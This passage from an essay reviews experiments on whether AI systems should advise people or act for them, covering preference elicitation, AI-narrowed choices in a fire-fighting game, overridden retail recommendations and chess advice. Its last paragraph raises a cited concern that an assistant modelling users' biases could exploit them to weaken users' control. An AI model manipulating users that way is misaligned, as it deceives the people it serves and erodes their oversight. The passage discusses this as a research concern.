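Each experiment with people covers only part of this comparison. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) comes closest to testing it directly. One online search tool asked people to fill in a form about their preferences and then listed the closest matches. Another showed people examples to criticise and learned their preferences from the criticisms. People who criticised examples made accurate decisions almost three times as often, with only slightly more effort.

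This supports the idea that people know more about what they want once they see some options. But a form is a crude way to ask, because its questions don't depend on earlier answers. Participants also made the final choice themselves with both tools, so the result doesn't show what happens when an assistant acts alone.

Another experiment tested whether people add anything to an AI system's own choices. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish. An AI system rated the tiles, and the player could choose only tiles rated close enough to the best one. A single setting controlled how close the rating had to be, so the player could have anything from no real choice to complete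 freedom.

At the best setting, players earned about 30 percent more reward than people playing alone and 2.3 percent more than the AI system alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the system, but people still contributed something, despite playing much worse than the system on their own. Both the players and the system knew the goal, so the system didn't have to learn what the players wanted. Players also couldn't reject all the options, so they lacked the protection that makes advice attractive when the assistant may have the wrong reward function.

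People reject a lot of advice when they can. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71 percent of a program's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8 percent overall. Overriding hurt with products in decline but helped with products whose sales were growing, probably because the merchants knew things that weren't yet in the sales data. At an acceptance rate of 29 percent, the hiker in the earlier example would be better off without advice.

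Adjusting advice to the people who receive it can help. In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program recommended a box size for each order, and workers sometimes chose a different box. When researchers changed the recommendations that workers were likely to override, overrides fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues found in experiments with people that less ambitious advice sometimes improved decisions more than recommending the optimal action did.

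The main argument for advice is that users can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but this may be least true of the users who need help most. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their answers after seeing a stronger or weaker player's answers. The advice didn't narrow the gap between weak and strong players, although good advice could have, partly because weaker players tended to lose more by keeping their own evaluation when the advice was better. The advisers were other people, and players may treat a computer's evaluation differently.

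De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could lead users to make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of those biases could exploit them to weaken the user's control. The simulated users in their experiments usually rejected bad suggestions, but real users may become less careful after a long series of good ones. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment similarly checked a plan less closely after answering questions about it.
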